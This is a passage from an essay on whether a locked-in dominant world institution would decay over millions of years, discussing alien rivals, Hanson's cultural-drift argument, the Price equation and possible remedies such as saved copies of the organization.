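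Alien civilizations are the one kind of rival that a dominant institution couldn't keep weak, because they might already be more powerful than the institution when it first met them. If defenders had a large enough advantage in space, each side could keep what it had. If not, nobody can say who would win. Finnveden and colleagues expect this meeting to be billions of years away, even under assumptions that favor alien life, so it would hardly affect the next few million years.

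### Whether a monopoly would decay

An institution that eliminates its rivals also loses the chance to learn from them. Robin Hanson objected to MacAskill in 2022 that even software rots. In later essays on cultural drift, he makes a broader argument about what happens when societies stop competing.

Hanson thinks cultures stayed well suited to survival because there were many of them and the poorly suited ones failed. A few centuries ago, the world had thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, all poor and exposed to famine, disease and war. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged most of them into a few large ones, and elites around the world now share many values. Peace and wealth let these cultures survive mistakes that would once have destroyed them. Their values still change, often because of activists, but selection removes few of the harmful changes. Hanson's main example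 is falling birth rates, which could eventually lead to small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, replacing the dominant culture.

In the extreme case of a single world order, the population would have only one member, so the selection term of the Price equation would be zero. Any change would have to come from within the institution, through the transmission term, and nothing outside it would tend to make that change an improvement.

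Hanson's argument is strong against a world government run by people. It is weaker against a locked-in institution, because error correction is designed to keep the transmission term at zero. The institution's final goals might not drift at all, but its competence still could, because its AI systems would keep learning, changing their methods and possibly picking up false beliefs, with no rival to expose them.

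Decay would matter less without a rival to exploit it. An institution with 99 times the power of everyone else combined could lose nine-tenths of its effectiveness and still be about ten times as strong as they were. But even at 0.1% a year, decay would erase its entire advantage in about 4,600 years, and people it had once found easy to control could become rivals. An institution meant to last a million years has to stop decaying completely or keep repairing the damage.

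A dominant institution could guard against decline by saving a working copy of its whole organization and going back to it whenever performance fell. It would need a reliable measure of performance, and an old copy might not suit a world that had changed since. It could also make its own departments compete, but it would judge the results by its own standards. If it were wrong about what makes people's lives go well, for instance, it could go on making them miserable for a million years without anyone outside to show that another way worked better.

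Stopping technological progress would make the saved copy more useful. Much software decays because the machines and programs around it change, and each repair makes the next one harder. Without those changes, the original version would keep working. The institution would be safer from its own decay, but its technology would be billions of years out of date by the time it met any alien civilization.
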